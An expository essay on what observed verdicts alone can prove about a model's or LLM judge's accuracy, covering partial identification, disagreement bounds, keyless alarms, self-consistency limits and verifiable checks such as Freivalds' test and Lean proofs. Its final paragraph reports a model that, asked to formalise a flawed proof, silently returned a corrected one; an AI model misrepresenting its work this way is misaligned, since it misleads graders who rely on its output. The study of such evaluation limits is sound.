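# Limits on what observed behaviour alone can prove about a model's reliability

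## Answers, judges and what it means for accuracy to be identified

Evaluators usually measure how often an AI model is right by comparing its answers with an answer key, a list of true verdicts (labels) established by other means. For many tasks no key exists, or experts charge too much to write one, so evaluators use judges instead. A judge is anything that gives a verdict on an answer: a person, a diagnostic test, a classifier (a program that sorts items into classes) or a large language model. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) describes judging by language models as the dominant way of evaluating language models. But judges also make mistakes, and without a key nobody can tell which verdicts are wrong. The problem is then what anyone can establish about the accuracy of the model, or of the judges, from the verdicts alone.

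Suppose a model has answered 10,000 questions, and three judges have each passed or failed every answer. Each answer is either correct or incorrect, but nobody has the answer key. Below are invented counts of the answers that received each pattern of verdicts. Each pattern lists the three judges in order, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, so 110 means that judges 1 and 2 passed an answer and judge 3 failed it.

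| Verdicts of judges 1, 2, 3 | Number of answers |
|---|---|
| 111 | 3,056 |
| 110 | 1,424 |
| 101 | 884 |
| 011 | 464 |
| 100 | 836 |
| 010 | 656 |
| 001 | 596 |
| 000 | 2,084 |

Judge 1 passed 6,200 answers, judge 2 passed 5,600 and judge 3 passed 5,000. A majority of the judges passed 5,828, or 58% of the answers. Nothing so far connects a majority's approval with correctness, so these counts don't establish that the model is 58% accurate.

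The table has eight rows, one for each pattern of verdicts from the three judges. Counting only the number of passes would merge 110 with 011, which mean different things if judge 1 is better than judge 3. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, compared the two methods on toxicity labels from three language models. Given some outside knowledge of each model's error rates, keeping track of which model gave which verdict roughly halved the range of possible results.

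### One problem with different unknowns

A few quantities recur throughout the subject.

- The true pass rate, θ, is the share of answers that are in fact correct. It is the accuracy of the model. In medicine the matching quantity is prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease.
- A judge's sensitivity is the chance that it passes a correct answer.
- Its specificity is the chance that it fails an incorrect one.
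- Its accuracy is the share of its verdicts that match the truth, which works out as θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × specificity.
- Youden's J, which W. J. Youden proposed in 1950, is sensitivity + specificity − 1.

A judge with a J of 1 is always correct. The commentary *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* explains that a judge's verdicts carry no information when J is 0 and mislead when J is negative. A judge can be highly accurate even with a J of 0. If the model is right 95% of the time, a judge that passes every answer is 95% accurate, but its sensitivity is 1 and its specificity is 0, so its J is 0.

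The share of answers that a judge passes has two parts, the correct answers it rightly passes and the incorrect ones it lets through:

pass rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity) = (1 − specificity) + θ × J

So the pass rate is a linear function of θ with slope J. If J is not zero, anyone who knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity can calculate θ from the pass rate, while someone with the answer key could count all three directly. Grading a model and grading its judges are the same problem, differing only in which terms of the equation are unknown. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) treats θ and the judge's two error rates as joint unknowns in a single calculation.

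Three fields bear on this problem. Medical statisticians have long had to assess tests without a gold standard, meaning a reference test that is never wrong. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, review 209 articles on cases where the gold standard is missing for some or all patients. Evans (2022), in *Confusion Matrices and Accuracy Statistics for Binary Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data*, applies the medical methods to classifiers and notes that for some conditions the only gold standard is an autopsy. Psychometrics, the theory of measuring people with tests, provides models of ability and difficulty as well as statistics of reliability. Partial identification, a branch of econometrics that Charles Manski began to develop systematically in 1989, works out the range of values consistent with the data and assumptions when these do not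 determine a single value.

### One judge that passes 62%

With judge 1 alone, the only available fact is a pass rate of 62%, which gives one equation in three unknowns. All of the following scenarios satisfy it.

| World | θ | Sensitivity | Specificity | J | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 0.62 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Weak model, lenient judge | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 74% |
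| Strong model, strict judge | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 78% |
| Verdicts unrelated to the truth | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0 | 45% |
| Judge always wrong | 0.38 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0% |

Two accounts of the world are observationally equivalent if they predict exactly the same data. These five are equivalent if the only data are judge 1's pass rate. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) defines a quantity as identified if no two different values of it are observationally equivalent. If several values fit the data, they form the identified set. For θ, that set includes every value from 0 to 1, because every answer could be wrong and the judge passed 62% of them anyway, or every answer could be right and the judge failed 38% of them. The judge's accuracy can also be anything from 0 to 100%.

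Now suppose someone knows, from outside the data, that judge 1 never fails a correct answer. All 3,800 answers that it failed must then be incorrect, so θ is at most 0.62. It could be much lower, because any number of the 6,200 answers that it passed may also be incorrect. The identified set has shrunk to the range from 0 to 0.62. Its ends are sharp bounds because each is the true value of θ in some world that fits both the data and what is known about the judge, so no calculation from the same information could tighten them. "At most 0.70" would also be true, but not sharp. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, calls such a wider set an outer region and points out that it is often easier to compute and sometimes good enough.

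Under the same assumption, the share of answers the judge fails that are incorrect is already identified. It is 100% in every world that fits the data, even though θ and the judge's specificity are still open. More generally, the criterion in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Temporal Observation Protocols* (2026) requires equivalent accounts to agree on the quantity of interest but lets them differ on everything else.

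### More answers and more judges

If the 10,000 answers are a random sample of what the model produces, judge 1's long-run pass rate might differ a little from 62% because of estimation error. The usual 95% margin of error is about one percentage point with 10,000 answers, and would shrink to about a tenth of a point with a million.

Collecting more answers does not reduce the lack of identification, because all five worlds above predict a pass rate of 62% for the first ten thousand answers and for the next ten billion. In 1949 the economist Tjalling Koopmans separated this problem from sampling error by imagining that the analyst already knows the full probability distribution of the observations, and asking what would still be uncertain. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, illustrates the point with surveys in which some outcomes are missing.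 A larger sample adds more missing outcomes as well as more observed ones. Without an answer key, every outcome is missing. Even if only the 10,000 answers matter, so that the pass rate has no sampling error, θ can still take any value.

Confidence intervals do not solve this problem. Chen and colleagues consider any procedure whose intervals cover θ at least 95% of the time in every possible world, including worlds where the verdicts carry no information. They prove that such a procedure must return the whole range from 0 to 1 at least 90% of the time, whatever the sample size.

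Adding more judges does not by itself determine θ either. We can label a quarter of the answers in each row of the three-judge table correct: 764 of the 3,056, 356 of the 1,424, and so on down to 521 of the 2,084. That makes 2,500 correct answers, so θ is 0.25, and the table has not changed. Labelling three quarters of them correct, or none, would fit the table equally well. Chen and colleagues give this proof for any number of judges. Counting the unknowns also suggests this result, since a full account must split each of the eight rows into correct and incorrect answers. That takes fifteen free numbers (sixteen shares that add up to one), and the table supplies seven.

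The judges' agreement does not rule out this perverse world, in which all three are worthless. Worthless judges who passed answers independently at these rates would agree unanimously on about 2,570 of the 10,000, whereas these three agreed on 5,140. Their verdicts therefore have some common cause, but it need not be correctness. Judges that all favour long, confident answers would agree with one another just as often. Chen and colleagues expect language models to share errors because the models share training text, benchmarks and methods. Assuming that correct answers get at least as many passes on average as incorrect ones does not rule out this world either, because that assumption allows the two averages to be equal, as they are here.

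### Provable, bounded and unknowable

This gives three possible verdicts on claims and quantities related to accuracy. A claim is provable if it holds in every world that fits the data. A quantity is bounded if the data narrow its range without fixing its value, and unknowable if they rule out none of its range. The claim "at least one judge made a mistake" is provable from the table with no assumptions, since the judges disagreed on 4,860 answers and cannot all have been right about those. Under the same conditions, θ is unknowable. In Lewbel's terms it is not even set identified, which happens only when all the possible values are observationally equivalent.

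Each of these conclusions depends on the stated assumptions. Manski sums up the logic of empirical inference as "assumptions + data → conclusions", so changing the assumptions can change the conclusions. Assuming that judge 1 never fails a correct answer moved θ from unknowable to bounded. Limits on error rates that come from outside the data have the same kind of effect. If the three judges' errors are independent once the truth about an answer is known, and each judge has a positive J, the judges' verdicts determine θ and every error rate exactly. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) applies this result to language-model judges. Calling θ "unknowable" therefore means that the given data and assumptions place no bounds on it, though other data or assumptions might.

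The data can also show that an assumption is false. For example, if all three judges were perfect, no world would fit the table, so they can't all be perfect. Most of the assumptions that matter are harder to disprove, and stronger assumptions make the inference less credible, which Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. Molinari describes the resulting practice, in which researchers start with the data alone, add assumptions one at a time, and report how each one changes the identified set.

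Many researchers dislike this because it often gives a wide interval. The statistician William Cochran helped propose worst-case calculations for survey non-response in 1954, but later played them down because the intervals were too wide to be useful. Manski replies that a wide interval shows how little the data support, and that choosing assumptions to get a single number only hides this. That seems right for accuracy claims. Someone who needs a narrower interval can find a better reason for an assumption or collect some labels.

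### Consistency and accuracy

A judge's consistency, meaning how often it repeats its verdict on the same answer, is easy to measure without an answer key. Inconsistency limits the judge's accuracy, meaning how often its verdict is right. Suppose a judge sees one answer many times and passes it 70% of the time. The answer is either correct or not, so the judge is right either 70% or 30% of the time. But consistency doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy, because a judge that never changes its verdict on an answer could be wrong every time.

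Norman and colleagues tested 21 language-model judges, collecting about 541,000 judgments, and found that a judge can be consistent but still biased. Many of the tasks asked which of two responses, A or B, was better. A judge that always picked A would be perfectly consistent on these tasks. Two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored above 0.95 for agreement with themselves on repeated runs but showed marked position bias. Across pairs shown in both orders, the share of wins for whichever response came first was 19 and 12.5 percentage points away from an even split, respectively.

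Taking a majority vote over repeated runs of the same judge has the same limit. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a majority vote needed 11 runs on average to recover, with 95% probability, the verdict that the judge reached over 50 runs, but that verdict can still be wrong. Ameur and colleagues show that, when runs are independent, voting moves the judge's accuracy on each kind of case further above or below 50%. A majority of 11 runs is right about 75% of the time if each run has a 60% chance of being right, and about 25% of the time if each run has a 40% chance.

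A less obvious problem is that reliability coefficients from psychometrics can reflect the answers being marked more than the judge's accuracy. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-point checklists, then computed KR-20, a standard measure of how consistently the items on a checklist rank the responses, which needs no labels. The judge's verdicts, 4.72% of which were wrong, gave a KR-20 of 0.5223, and the true verdicts gave 0.5231. The two values were close partly by luck, because the judge's errors happened to cluster in a way that raised the coefficient. In simulations at the same error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the responses varied in quality.

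Agreement between different judges also does not establish that they are accurate. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of legal reasoning on European Court of Human Rights cases, found that its language-model judges were consistent with one another, but that each correlated only weakly (0.16 to 0.33) with the average score of three human annotators. The paper concludes that "reliability is not validity". However, the human average is itself an unreliable standard. On comprehensiveness, the annotators' agreement coefficient was 0.09, where 1 would be perfect agreement, so disagreement among the annotators may partly explain the weak correlations.

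## What agreement and disagreement alone can rule out

Agreement between judges can't show that they are accurate, but disagreement can show that they make mistakes, and it sets a minimum on how many. The argument assumes only that an answer key exists, even if nobody has it. When two judges give opposite verdicts on an answer, exactly one of them is wrong. When they agree, either both are right or both are wrong. Counting up the errors gives

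error rate of judge A + error rate of judge B = disagreement rate + 2 × (share of answers that both get wrong)

The last term can't be negative, so the two error rates must add up to at least the disagreement rate. If there are more than two possible verdicts, the judges can also disagree when both are wrong. That adds to the errors, so the minimum still holds.

In the three-judge table, judges 1 and 2 disagree on 2,840 of the 10,000 answers (rows 101, 011, 100 and 010), or 28.4%. At least one of them is therefore wrong on 14.2% of the answers or more. Judges 2 and 3 disagree on 35.6%, so at least one of them is wrong on 17.8% or more.

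The same counting works for the whole panel. The three judges split on 4,860 answers, and one or two of them are wrong on each. On the other 5,140 they are all right or all wrong. That makes at least 4,860 errors and at most 25,140 among the 30,000 verdicts, so the judges' mean accuracy lies between 0.162 and 0.838, and both extremes are consistent with the observed votes.

Madani, Pennock and Flake (2004), in *Co-Validation*, used the disagreement of two independently trained classifiers on unlabelled data to estimate their errors. *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* (2020) proves the equation above, averaged over pairs of classifiers, and applies it to voting. If two pairs of judges have the same average error rate, the pair that disagrees more has fewer errors in common, and a majority vote can correct errors that the judges don't share. So disagreement is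 evidence of individual errors, but at a given average error rate, more disagreement also means a vote can correct more of them. Without labels, though, we know only the disagreement, not the error rate.

The minimum may be far below the true error rate. *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement* (Jiang and Baek, 2022) considers two neural networks trained on the same data from different random seeds. Their disagreement rate could have been anything from zero to twice their error rate, but it was very close to the error rate itself. If judges 1 and 2 behaved like those networks, each would err on about 28% of the answers, twice the proven minimum. Jiang and Baek needed labels to discover this pattern, though, and nothing in the table shows that it applies to these judges.

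### Three keys for one table

The table is compatible with every possible key, meaning every way of marking the 10,000 answers correct or incorrect. Three of these keys give the following results.

| Key | θ | Accuracy of judge 1 | Accuracy of judge 2 | Accuracy of judge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The majority's verdicts | 0.583 | 0.870 | 0.846 | 0.798 |
| Judge 3's verdicts | 0.500 | 0.668 | 0.644 | 1.000 |
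| The opposite of the majority's verdicts | 0.417 | 0.130 | 0.154 | 0.202 |

Judge 3 is the worst of the panel under the first key and perfect under the second. The third key completely reverses the first ranking. The table therefore cannot prove that any of these judges is better than another, but it does limit the size of any gap. Two judges' scores can differ only because of answers on which they disagree, so the accuracies of judges 1 and 2 differ by at most 28.4 percentage points.

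Evaluators often score judges against the panel's own majority, which amounts to choosing the first key. This key matches the verdict of most judges on every answer, so no other key gives the panel a higher mean accuracy. An evaluator who reports the resulting 0.838 as the judges' accuracy is therefore reporting the upper bound.

### Why θ stays open

The disagreements limit how good the judges can be, but they still leave θ completely open. Chen and colleagues prove this in one line, as their Proposition 1. Let p be the share of all answers that fall in a given row of the table, q₁ the share of correct answers that fall in it, and q₀ the share of incorrect answers that do. In each row,

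p = θ × q₁ + (1 − θ) × q₀

Unless some assumption rules out q₁ = q₀, both can equal p. The right-hand side is then θp + (1 − θ)p = p for every value of θ. The earlier case in which a quarter of every row was correct is an example.

Chen and colleagues consider several versions of the assumption that correct answers get more passes. All of them allow correct and incorrect answers to get passes at exactly the same rates, so the one-line proof still works. The mildest version is the comparison of averages from the previous section. A stronger one, first-order stochastic dominance, requires correct answers to be at least as likely as incorrect ones to get any given number of passes or more. A still stronger one, the monotone likelihood ratio, requires that an extra pass never lower the odds that an answer is correct.

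Assuming that correct answers get strictly more passes on average than incorrect ones barely narrows the range of possible θ. In the earlier example, where a quarter of the answers in every row are correct, we can relabel one incorrect answer in row 111 as correct and one correct answer in row 000 as incorrect. θ is still 0.25 and the table is unchanged, but the assumption now holds. The same change works for any other mixture of correct and incorrect answers. To narrow θ, we need to assume how large the difference in passes is, for example by assuming limits on the judges' error rates.

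This also explains the earlier result about confidence intervals (Chen and colleagues' Theorem 1). If the verdicts carry no information, the data look the same whether θ is 0 or 1. A 95% interval can leave out each value at most 5% of the time, so it must include both at least 90% of the time. Using another kind of set doesn't help, since the set must still cover at least 95% of the range on average. The usual interval around the majority's pass rate, 58.3% plus or minus one point, is therefore not a confidence interval for θ.

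### Alarms that need no key

Every claim that the table can prove about the judges comes from searching over keys. There are 2 to the power of 10,000 keys, but nobody has to try them one by one, because only the number of correct answers in each row matters. That leaves eight unknowns, each between zero and the number of answers in its row. Judge 1's correct verdicts, for instance, are the correct answers in the four rows it passed plus the incorrect answers in the four rows it failed. Its accuracy is therefore a linear function of the eight unknowns, as is every other judge's. Finding the largest or smallest value of such a function within these limits is a linear program, which ordinary software solves quickly.

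One useful program computes the highest accuracy that the worst judge on the panel could have. For the three-judge table, this is 82.2%. Reversing the majority key on 240 of the answers where judge 3 was outvoted gives the judges accuracies of 84.6%, 82.2% and 82.2%. Judges 2 and 3 disagree too often for both to be more accurate than that. So if a vendor promised that each of these judges was at least 85% accurate, the verdicts alone would prove the promise false.

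*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) turns this idea into an alarm. The user sets a requirement, such as that every judge must be right more than half the time on each kind of item. For every possible composition of the answer key, meaning how many items truly have each label, the alarm works out how many verdicts each judge could have got right. It goes off if there is no composition that all the judges could meet the requirement under. It can't go off falsely, provided that an answer key exists and the search is done properly.

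The paper's example shows why the second condition matters. It uses 25 items from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which graders compare two chatbot responses and choose response a, response b or a tie. One grader is GPT-4 and the other is the majority view of the benchmark's authors. The paper's text and tables are inconsistent about which is which, so the graders are labelled only "first" and "second" here. Their verdicts compare as follows.

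| | Second grader: a | Second grader: b | Second grader: tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grader: a | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| First grader: b | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| First grader: tie | 1 | 6 | 3 |

An answer key for 25 items with three labels can have 351 compositions (counts of each label). Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, reports that under none of them are both graders more than 50% accurate on every label, so the alarm rings. The paper also reports that the alarm would ring for these items at any threshold above 46%.

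The counts contradict both claims. Suppose the second grader's labels are all correct. The first grader is then right on 3 of the 4 items labelled a (75%), 10 of the 18 labelled b (56%) and all 3 ties. Both graders are above 50% on every label, so an alarm set at 50% should not have gone off.

An alarm that requires both graders to be right on more than two-thirds of the items with each label would correctly go off here. The second grader chose a only 4 times, so meeting that requirement would limit the key to at most 5 items labelled a. The first grader chose b 10 times, which allows at most 14 items labelled b, and the second grader's 3 ties allow at most 4 true ties. These limits total 23 items, but the test has 25. A requirement of at least two-thirds could be met if the key had 6 items labelled a, 15 labelled b and 4 ties, so two-thirds is the correct threshold for this example.

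The simple disagreement count also proves something here. The graders disagree on 9 items, so they made at least 9 errors between them, and one of them made at least 5. They can't both be 84% correct, which would allow only 4 errors each. (The item-by-item list in Corrada-Emmanuel's second paper shows 11 disagreements, which would make the conclusion slightly stronger.)

For this example, the votes of other human experts provide an approximate answer key. Against that key, the first grader made 11 errors and the second made 10, for a combined 21, more than twice the guaranteed total. The first was right on only 25% of the items labelled a, and the second on only 14% of the ties. Both graders did fall short of 50%, as the paper says, but showing this required the key.

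Even when it works properly, an alarm can't identify the judge at fault, because a different judge may fail under each possible answer key. It also misses shared mistakes, and the documentation of ntqr, Corrada-Emmanuel's software for these alarms, warns that the test finds no problem when two classifiers are wrong in the same way. Complete agreement between two experts proves that they are equally accurate, but their shared accuracy could be anything from zero to 100%. Corrada-Emmanuel slightly overstates this by writing that no evaluation of the two can be excluded when they agree completely.

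The assumption that an answer key exists may be wrong. Human experts on MT-Bench agree with one another about 80% of the time. If each comparison has a right answer, two experts who disagree on 20% of them can't both be more than 90% correct. Corrada-Emmanuel suggests that researchers who build answer keys from expert votes should publish this kind of limit with them. Doing so would take little work and be more informative than giving the agreement rate alone. But someone who believes the experts are more accurate than the limit allows could instead conclude that some of the comparisons have no right answer.

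### What repeated runs can rule out

A model's answers to the same question can also disagree across runs. Suppose the question has one correct answer, and the model's most common answer appears in a fraction m of runs. The correct answer can't appear more often than the most common one, so the model's accuracy on that question is at most m. Averaging m over many questions gives an upper limit on its overall accuracy.

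With only two possible answers, accuracy also has a minimum of 1 − m, which is 30% for the earlier judge that split 70 to 30. If a judge splits evenly, we know even without an answer key that it is right exactly half the time. The range from 1 − m to m widens as the judge becomes more consistent, so repeated runs establish less about the accuracy of a more consistent judge.

Nowak (2025), in *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs*, calls 1 − m the self-consistency error and shows that a small number of runs understates it on average. A judge that tosses a fair coin has an m of 0.5 in the long run, but in ten runs its most common verdict will take about 62% of the total on average, because one side usually comes out ahead. The cap is still exact for those ten runs, but it is too high for the judge's long-run accuracy. Nowak also works out how to divide a fixed number of model calls between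 questions and runs per question. With 10,000 calls, his bound on the estimation error is smallest at about 63 questions with 160 runs each, which is far more repetition than most evaluators use.

Changing something that shouldn't matter is often a better test than plain repetition. When Norman and colleagues swapped the order of the two responses, they also recorded how often the judge's preferred response changed. The two orders can be treated as two judges, so the disagreement bound applies. On JudgeBench, a benchmark where one response is objectively correct, GPT-4o-mini changed its preference on 38% of pairs, so its error rate, averaged over the two orders, must be at least 19%. Llama 3.3 70B changed its preference on 25.3% of pairs, so its average error rate must be at least about 13%.

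JudgeBench has labels, so we can see how much error these minimums miss. GPT-4o-mini's verdicts differed from the labels on 32% of pairs and Llama's on 34%. Llama looked considerably better than GPT-4o-mini on the swap test but was slightly worse when judged against the labels. Plain repetition would have been even more misleading. Qwen 3 8B, the steadiest judge in the study, matched the labels on only 64.5% of pairs, where guessing would match about half.

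The models being graded show the same pattern. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 samples from OpenAI's 2025 GPT-4.1 family, collected by members of a graduate course who asked the models each question 50 times. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions with four options, GPT-4.1 gave its most common answer in 89% of runs on average. Judging by the runs alone, its accuracy could be as high as 89%. But when at least 80% of the runs agreed, the most common answer was wrong 48% of the time. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent, at 82%, but slightly more accurate.

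Ding ran a smaller check on newer Anthropic models, with 48 questions and ten runs each. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on most of the questions, and its most common answer was wrong on 36% of those.

On several questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same wrong answer in all 50 runs. Ding notes that a few questions may have faulty answer keys, but that is unlikely to explain an error rate of 48%. Part of the consistency came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer kept the same content in every order on only 56% of them. On the rest, its answers conflicted, so at least one must have been wrong. The unshuffled runs could not reveal this.

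In this study, the rank correlation between agreement and correctness ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 across the models and benchmarks, where 1 would be a perfect match. Someone with no other information should therefore trust an answer somewhat more if the model keeps repeating it. How much more has to be measured, and Ding needed the answer key to do that.

In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) investigated why wrong answers attract so much agreement. They used Ding's data to estimate how often GPT-4.1 gave each answer to a question, then simulated independent draws with the same frequencies. On GPQA, these draws reproduced 81 to 93% of the agreement found when the most common answer was wrong. On AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers, they reproduced 59 to 78%. For five models with downloadable weights, they reproduced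 nearly all of it on both benchmarks. Much of the agreement on wrong answers can therefore be explained by the model giving one wrong answer to a question more often than any other answer, and further runs make that answer more certain to come out as the most common.

In medicine, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that models which applied concepts more consistently were also more vulnerable to mistakes confirmed by clinicians, even after allowing for the models' benchmark scores. This is an association in a single case study, but it is a reason to be wary of choosing a model for its consistency.

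Repeated sampling may reveal a smaller share of errors as models get larger. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, define a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that a model repeats, in the same or equivalent words, every time they sample it. They drew 15 samples per question, in addition to the model's default answer, from nine Qwen and Llama models of different sizes. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. They also tested semantic entropy, a method that flags an answer as doubtful when repeated samples differ in meaning. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.82 and 0.92 at telling inconsistent errors from correct answers, but only 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent errors.

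## Tasks whose answers can be checked without a key

Disagreement can only prove that someone has made a mistake. On some tasks, though, we can also prove that a model's answer is right, because checking it takes much less work than finding it. For example, factoring a number hundreds of digits long can take months of computing, but anyone can check the proposed factors in a moment by multiplying them.

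### Multiplying by a random vector

Suppose a model receives two n-by-n matrices, A and B, and returns a matrix C as their product. The obvious check is to multiply A by B again, which takes about n³ multiplications by the schoolbook method. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds described a cheaper one:

1. Toss a fair coin n times to get a random vector r of 0s and 1s.
2. Compute Br, then A(Br), and separately Cr.
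3. Fail C if the two results differ.

Each round multiplies a matrix by a vector three times, which takes about 3n² multiplications. Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the model returns a matrix C with 51 instead of 50. With r = (1, 1), A(Br) is (41, 93) and Cr is (41, 94), so the check rejects C. With r = (1, 0), both are (19, 43), so the check misses the error.

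A correct product always passes, while a wrong one passes a single round with a chance of at most one half. To see why, let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry in some row i and column j. The i-th entry of Dr is a sum, and the coin for position j determines whether that nonzero entry is included. Whatever the other coins gave, at most one of the two outcomes makes the sum zero. The chance of missing an error in all of k independent rounds is therefore at most 2^-k, which is less than one in a million after 20 rounds.

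This chance comes entirely from the tester's coin tosses, so it is the same for every kind of question and every model, even one trying to deceive the tester, as long as the tester tosses the coins after the model has answered. This assumes exact arithmetic, since rounding forces the tester to tolerate small differences.

Freivalds' test is thus a judge with a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of at least 1 − 2^-k. Suppose it checks 10,000 matrix products with 20 rounds each and passes 6,200. The chance that it passed even one wrong product is below 1%, so we can be 99% confident that θ for these answers is exactly 0.62. Judge 1 had the same pass rate in the three-judge table, but we could infer nothing about θ from it.

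### Programs that check programs

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan generalised this idea in 1989. Their program checker takes a program P, which is supposed to compute some function, and one input x. It can also call P on other inputs. It must meet two conditions, each with a chance of failure that the user can make as small as they like:

- If P is correct on every input, the checker passes P's answer on x.
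- If P's answer on x is wrong, the checker fails it.

If a program P is right on input x but wrong on other inputs, the checker may accept or reject its answer on x. Blum and Kannan also wanted the checker's own work, apart from its calls to P, to be faster than solving the problem again.

One of their checkers is for graph isomorphism, the problem of whether two networks of points and lines are the same except for the names of the points. If P answers yes, the checker uses more calls to P to work out which names match, then tests the match directly. If P answers no, the checker secretly picks one of the two graphs at random, shuffles its names, and asks P whether the result matches the first graph. If the graphs really are different, a correct program answers yes exactly when the first graph was picked. But if they are the same, the shuffled copy could have come from either one, so P's answer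 agrees with the pick only half the time. Twenty rounds again leave less than a one-in-a-million chance of missing the error.

In 1990 Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed how to test a program as a whole. Their best-known test is for linear functions. A function f that turns a string of n bits into a single bit is linear if f(x ⊕ y) = f(x) ⊕ f(y) for all x and y, where ⊕ means adding bit by bit without carrying, so that 1 ⊕ 1 = 0. Each round draws x and y at random and checks this equation, which takes three calls to the program and no answer key.

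A linear function always passes. If f differs from every linear function on at least a fraction δ of inputs, it fails each round with a probability of at least δ, as Mihir Bellare and colleagues proved in the mid-1990s. A program that differs from every linear function on at least 1% of inputs would therefore pass 300 rounds with a probability of at most 0.99^300, or about 5%.

Passing shows that the program is close to some linear function, but not necessarily the intended one. Suppose the program should return 1 when a 64-bit string has an odd number of 1s. A program that ignores the last bit when counting and a program that always returns 0 are both linear, so they pass every round, but each is wrong on exactly half of all inputs.

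To rule out programs that compute the wrong linear function, the tester needs outside information, such as a few known answers. Any two different linear functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a program within 1% of the wrong one is right at most 51% of the time. Its chance of matching ten known answers on random inputs is at most 0.12%. Without the linearity test, showing 99% accuracy with 95% confidence would take about 300 known answers, all matched. The result applies only to inputs drawn evenly from all possible strings, which may be nothing like the inputs that users send.

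### Machine-checked proofs

Proofs are hard to find, but a computer can check one step by step if someone writes it in a formal language. Lean is a proof assistant, a program for writing and checking such proofs, and its core checker is called the kernel.

In November 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, which means the best possible method for multiplying large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 arithmetic operations. One round of Freivalds' test checks a product in about n² operations, so for large matrices it takes fewer operations than any method of redoing the multiplication.

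Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes the short Lean file that states the theorem. The file defines programs that add, subtract and multiply, and defines the exponent as the lowest growth rate in the number of operations that they can achieve. The theorem is that this exponent equals 9/4 over every field (a number system with the usual four operations). *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that two kernels accepted an independent rebuild of the 257,771-line proof. The proof has no gaps and uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

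That settles the formal statement without anyone having to trust the model or follow its 111-page paper. But the paper's main theorem goes further. It allows programs to divide, and it gives a lower bound of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for every n from 2 upwards. The Lean theorem covers neither division nor this explicit bound. Leaving out division makes little difference to the exponent, as Maier explains, because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 how to remove divisions over infinite fields, but the bound for each n still depends on the written proof.

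People also have to decide whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains that Lean can't do this. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake is fairly harmless, since nobody can prove a false statement in Lean. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are worse. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Karazoupis deliberately wrote a faulty version of Goldbach's conjecture (every even number from 4 up is the sum of two primes). It replaced the exact equation with a difference that Lean cuts off at zero, so the primes 3 and 3 counted as a solution for every even number from 6 up. All six kernel checks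 accepted the proof.

Reading the statement can be a lot of work. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and just stating the theorem takes about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena reports not having met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases, and calls the existence of the proof by far the best evidence that the statement is right. That seems reasonable for a complete list, because a wrong definition would probably leave a group out and make the theorem false. But the existence of a proof would not have exposed the error in the faulty Goldbach statement.

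Of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume it did.

A valid formal proof also doesn't show that the model's written argument is correct. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement about a cubic polynomial, with a proof that factored the polynomial incorrectly. They asked the model to write that argument in Lean, and it returned a valid proof with the correct factors. Using the Lean check to grade the original argument would therefore have marked a wrong proof as correct.

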